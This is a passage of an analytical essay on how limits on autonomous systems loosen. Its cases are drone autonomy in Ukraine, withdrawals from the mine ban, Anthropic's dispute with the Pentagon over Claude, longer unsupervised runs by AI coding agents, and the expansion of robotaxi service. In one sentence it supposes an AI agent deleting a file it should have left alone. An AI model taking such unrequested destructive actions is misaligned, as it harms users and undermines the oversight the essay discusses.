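In 2021 the ICRC warned that, without agreed limits, armies would use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas, for longer and in cities. It also noted that making a remote-controlled weapon autonomous may take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

In Ukraine, jamming has created a strong incentive for such upgrades. An operator who steers a small attack drone by video often loses the link as the drone approaches its target. Both sides have therefore used software that locks onto a target the operator has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones per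 hit instead of nearly seven.

Locking onto a target that a person chose does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But a drone that can recognise and follow a vehicle already has much of the equipment it needs to find a vehicle by itself. The table separates well-documented use from claims that outsiders have found hard to check.

| Trend the ICRC warned of | Well documented in Ukraine | Claimed by makers or one side |
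|---|---|---|
| More AI in targeting | Drones that lock onto a target their operator chose | Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can find and select targets itself |
| More types of target, including people | Drones attack soldiers and many kinds of vehicle, normally with an operator choosing each target | The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without an operator |
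| Larger areas and longer periods | Drones and loitering munitions that fly further and for longer | Developers say that groups of drones can divide up an attack among themselves |
| Use in cities | Frequent drone attacks on cities such as Kherson, with people steering | Little specific evidence of autonomous target selection in cities |
| Less supervision | Jamming can leave nobody able to stop a drone in its final approach | Makers advertise drones that need no link after launch |

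Changes in how drones reach their targets are better documented than changes in who or what chooses those targets. This fits the ICRC's accounts of general practice, which describe much the same restraint and supervision in its 2025 paper as in its 2021 one, although the ICRC also warned in 2025 that the constraints are loosening. Some limits may have widened unnoticed, since a wrecked drone rarely shows whether a person or software chose its target.

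Kherson also shows that autonomy is not the only danger. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had committed crimes against humanity there by deliberately attacking civilians, choosing each target themselves while watching through the drones' cameras.

### The mine ban and the states that left it

Anti-personnel mines provide a longer record of how limits fare under pressure. A 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted where armies could lay mines, and states added time limits in 1996. Many governments thought this was not enough. According to the ICRC, armed forces used mines much less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable consequences for civilians. In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997, outside the CCW and its consensus rule. That December, 122 states signed.

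A ban on mines is easier to verify than rules about fences and timers, because any mine in an army's stores breaks it, apart from a few kept for training. The parties to the ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but Russia, China and the United States never joined.

Five states that border Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland's government pointed to its long border with Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister warned that weakening the ban would make it easier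 for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

The withdrawals support the critics, because the states that left were facing a rival, Russia, that had never accepted the ban. But Russia's freedom to use mines was not enough by itself to make them leave, since Finland and Poland both joined in 2012, when Russia was already outside the treaty. They left after they came to think a Russian attack was more likely. The five states also remain parties to the 1996 rules, so weaker limits still apply to them.

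The treaty's exit clause may even have encouraged them to leave early. As with the CCW, a state that is at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, though the notice is only six months. A government that expects a war therefore has a reason to withdraw before it starts. The clause prevents Ukraine from withdrawing while it is at war. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the text has no provision for suspension.

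### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

Competition between suppliers can also weaken a limit. From March 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, used a version of Anthropic's model Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these terms "a purely contractual limit". They were a soft limit because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department was using the model.

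In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them.

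Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency production powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture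 of anyone's life.

The department mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for a waiver. If so, that would be a serious drawback in an attack that lasts minutes. Anthropic replied that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

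The two sides disagreed less about the uses. In February, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by the radio station WFMD said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who could set the limits and who could later change them, as in Geneva.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called that deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff, and later apologised for the message. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from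 an Anthropic researcher*.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so the case went to two courts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found no evidence that the company could access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

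On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

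Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. Under the majority's reading, she warned, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court has overturned similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case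 Next?*, 2026).

In the payoff table, Anthropic is the supplier that kept narrow limits and lost business to rivals. Even a complete victory in court would not restore the limits, because the department could still buy from other suppliers. If Anthropic lost, the government could also penalise a supplier for keeping limits, which would give the others more reason to widen theirs. Neither outcome means that the department will use AI in the two ways Anthropic ruled out. American law and Directive 3000.09 still apply, but the government can change the directive without asking any supplier.

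### AI agents work for longer without a person

Users have been giving AI agents more freedom. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the 99.9th percentile for how long Claude Code worked without interruption rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was fairly steady and did not jump when new models came out, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks.

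Some of this widening looks justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a higher success rate doesn't show that an agent works safely, because it can fix a program and still delete a file it should have left alone.

These figures measure approval and supervision more than operating limits. A developer who turns off permission prompts may still confine the agent to one folder. The figures also don't show that competition was the cause, since many users find prompts tiresome. Competitive pressure is still plausible, because a software company whose agents wait overnight for approval will release its product later than a rival whose agents keep working.

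### How driverless taxis got more room

A company can widen the limits on an autonomous system gradually, as Waymo has done with its driverless taxis. In 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. By mid-2024 its Phoenix area covered 315 square miles, and in November 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways in three metropolitan areas. As it expanded the service, Waymo published comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers.

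In California, Waymo needs state approval to widen the limits on its cars. One agency approves the conditions in which the cars may drive, and another approves passenger service. In March 2024 the second agency allowed Waymo to expand in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco, despite objections from local officials.

Requiring outside approval to loosen limits does not always work. In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, one of its taxis dragged an injured pedestrian. The state then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the crash. Regulators depend on companies to report honestly, and a company competing for territory has a reason to hide bad news.

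Good overall safety figures can also hide a specific weakness. In autumn 2025 federal investigators began examining reports that Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled its software to fix the problem. These errors barely affect the crash rate if no child is hit, but they matter a great deal to a city deciding whether to allow the cars.

Tesla expanded its service area faster than Waymo. Its taxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 in roughly 20 square miles and covered more than 200 by the end of October. Tesla had not published safety evidence comparable to Waymo's for this service, and it asked regulators to keep the descriptions of its crashes confidential. But it kept an employee in each car during that expansion, so human supervision partly made up for the missing evidence.

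### Telling justified widening from drift

A limit can be widened for good reasons. Keeping Waymo within 50 square miles forever would have left more people to drive themselves, probably with more injuries. Widening is justified if someone decides on it openly, using evidence about the new conditions, and can reverse it if the results are bad. Drift happens when a limit loosens because nothing has gone wrong yet, a rival has loosened its own, or nobody restored it after an emergency. Citigroup, for example, loosened a trading control in March 2020 and then did not review it for two years.

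The refund agent shows how much evidence a wider limit might need. If the agent has issued n refunds without an error, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If each error could lose v dollars and the owner will accept an expected loss of L dollars per refund, then:

n ≥ 3v/L

With a maximum refund of $40 and an acceptable average loss of 4 cents per refund, the owner needs 3,000 refunds without an error. Raising the maximum to $400 requires 30,000, because each mistake could cost ten times as much.

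Those 30,000 refunds would still be weak evidence about larger ones if they were all small, since fraudsters will try harder for $400 than for $40. The owner could raise the maximum to $100 first, have an employee check the larger refunds, and look for new kinds of error before going further. Similarly, a weapon's perfect record against ships on the open sea provides little evidence about how it would perform against trucks on a busy road.

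### What could hold the line

Requiring evidence before a system's limits are widened slows down the companies that comply. The requirement therefore works best when it applies to every competitor, as California's permits do. A shop that tests its agent for six months may lose customers to one that does no testing, but neither gains by skipping the tests if both need the results to get insurance or a licence.

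Having a party other than the user set the limits helps only if that party can observe what the user does and the user cannot switch to another provider. Anthropic's terms met neither condition. A broker on a stock exchange is in a stronger position under the American market access rule, because it controls the checks itself and every other broker must apply similar ones.

Reviewers inside the same organisation need enough staff and authority to refuse requests to widen the limits. Bot Mutiny reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, only three of the ten authorised positions for responsible AI were filled. Reviewers in that position are unlikely to slow down senior officials who want wider limits.

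Reviewing a system after each change prevents an old approval from covering a new system. For example, before the Pentagon used a new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud companies tested it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. An army or company should also review a limit when the surroundings or the task change, even if the software has not. If a limit is loosened in an emergency, the change could expire automatically, so that extending it requires a new decision. If Citigroup's looser threshold had expired after 90 days, someone would have had to justify extending it in the summer of 2020.

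Binding rules address the incentive most directly because they also restrict rivals. Within one country, a legislature can impose them on every supplier and on the government. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to do this through the annual defence bill for 2027. A law would also address the Pentagon's objection to a company's veto, since elected representatives would set the limits.

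Binding rules between countries are harder to get and to keep. The Geneva talks have produced only a mandate to continue until 2028, and the mine ban lost members that border a state that had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be more durable if it included the main military powers and if some violations could be detected. Inspectors could check that stockpiled weapons have a working self-destruct mechanism, or examine sealed launch records after a suspected violation. States would still have to trust each other about software, because an army can change it within minutes of an inspector leaving.
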